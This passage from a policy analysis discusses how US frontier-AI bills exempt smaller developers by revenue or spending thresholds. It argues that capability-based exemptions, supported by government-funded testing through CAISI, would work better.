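Most of the American proposals try to solve this by exempting smaller developers, but the way they define "smaller" can defeat the purpose. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly independent audit only of developers that over three years have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million. A start-up that spent billions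 on a model and gave it away could avoid the audit because its revenue was too low, although by premise 1 it is the kind of company most tempted to publish.

Exemptions based on what a model can do would avoid that problem, but someone has to test the model first. A government could pay for the first round of tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists five large American developers that give it early access. Offering smaller developers the same service, including tests in biology, would remove much of the cost they could reasonably complain about, though they would still face the delay.
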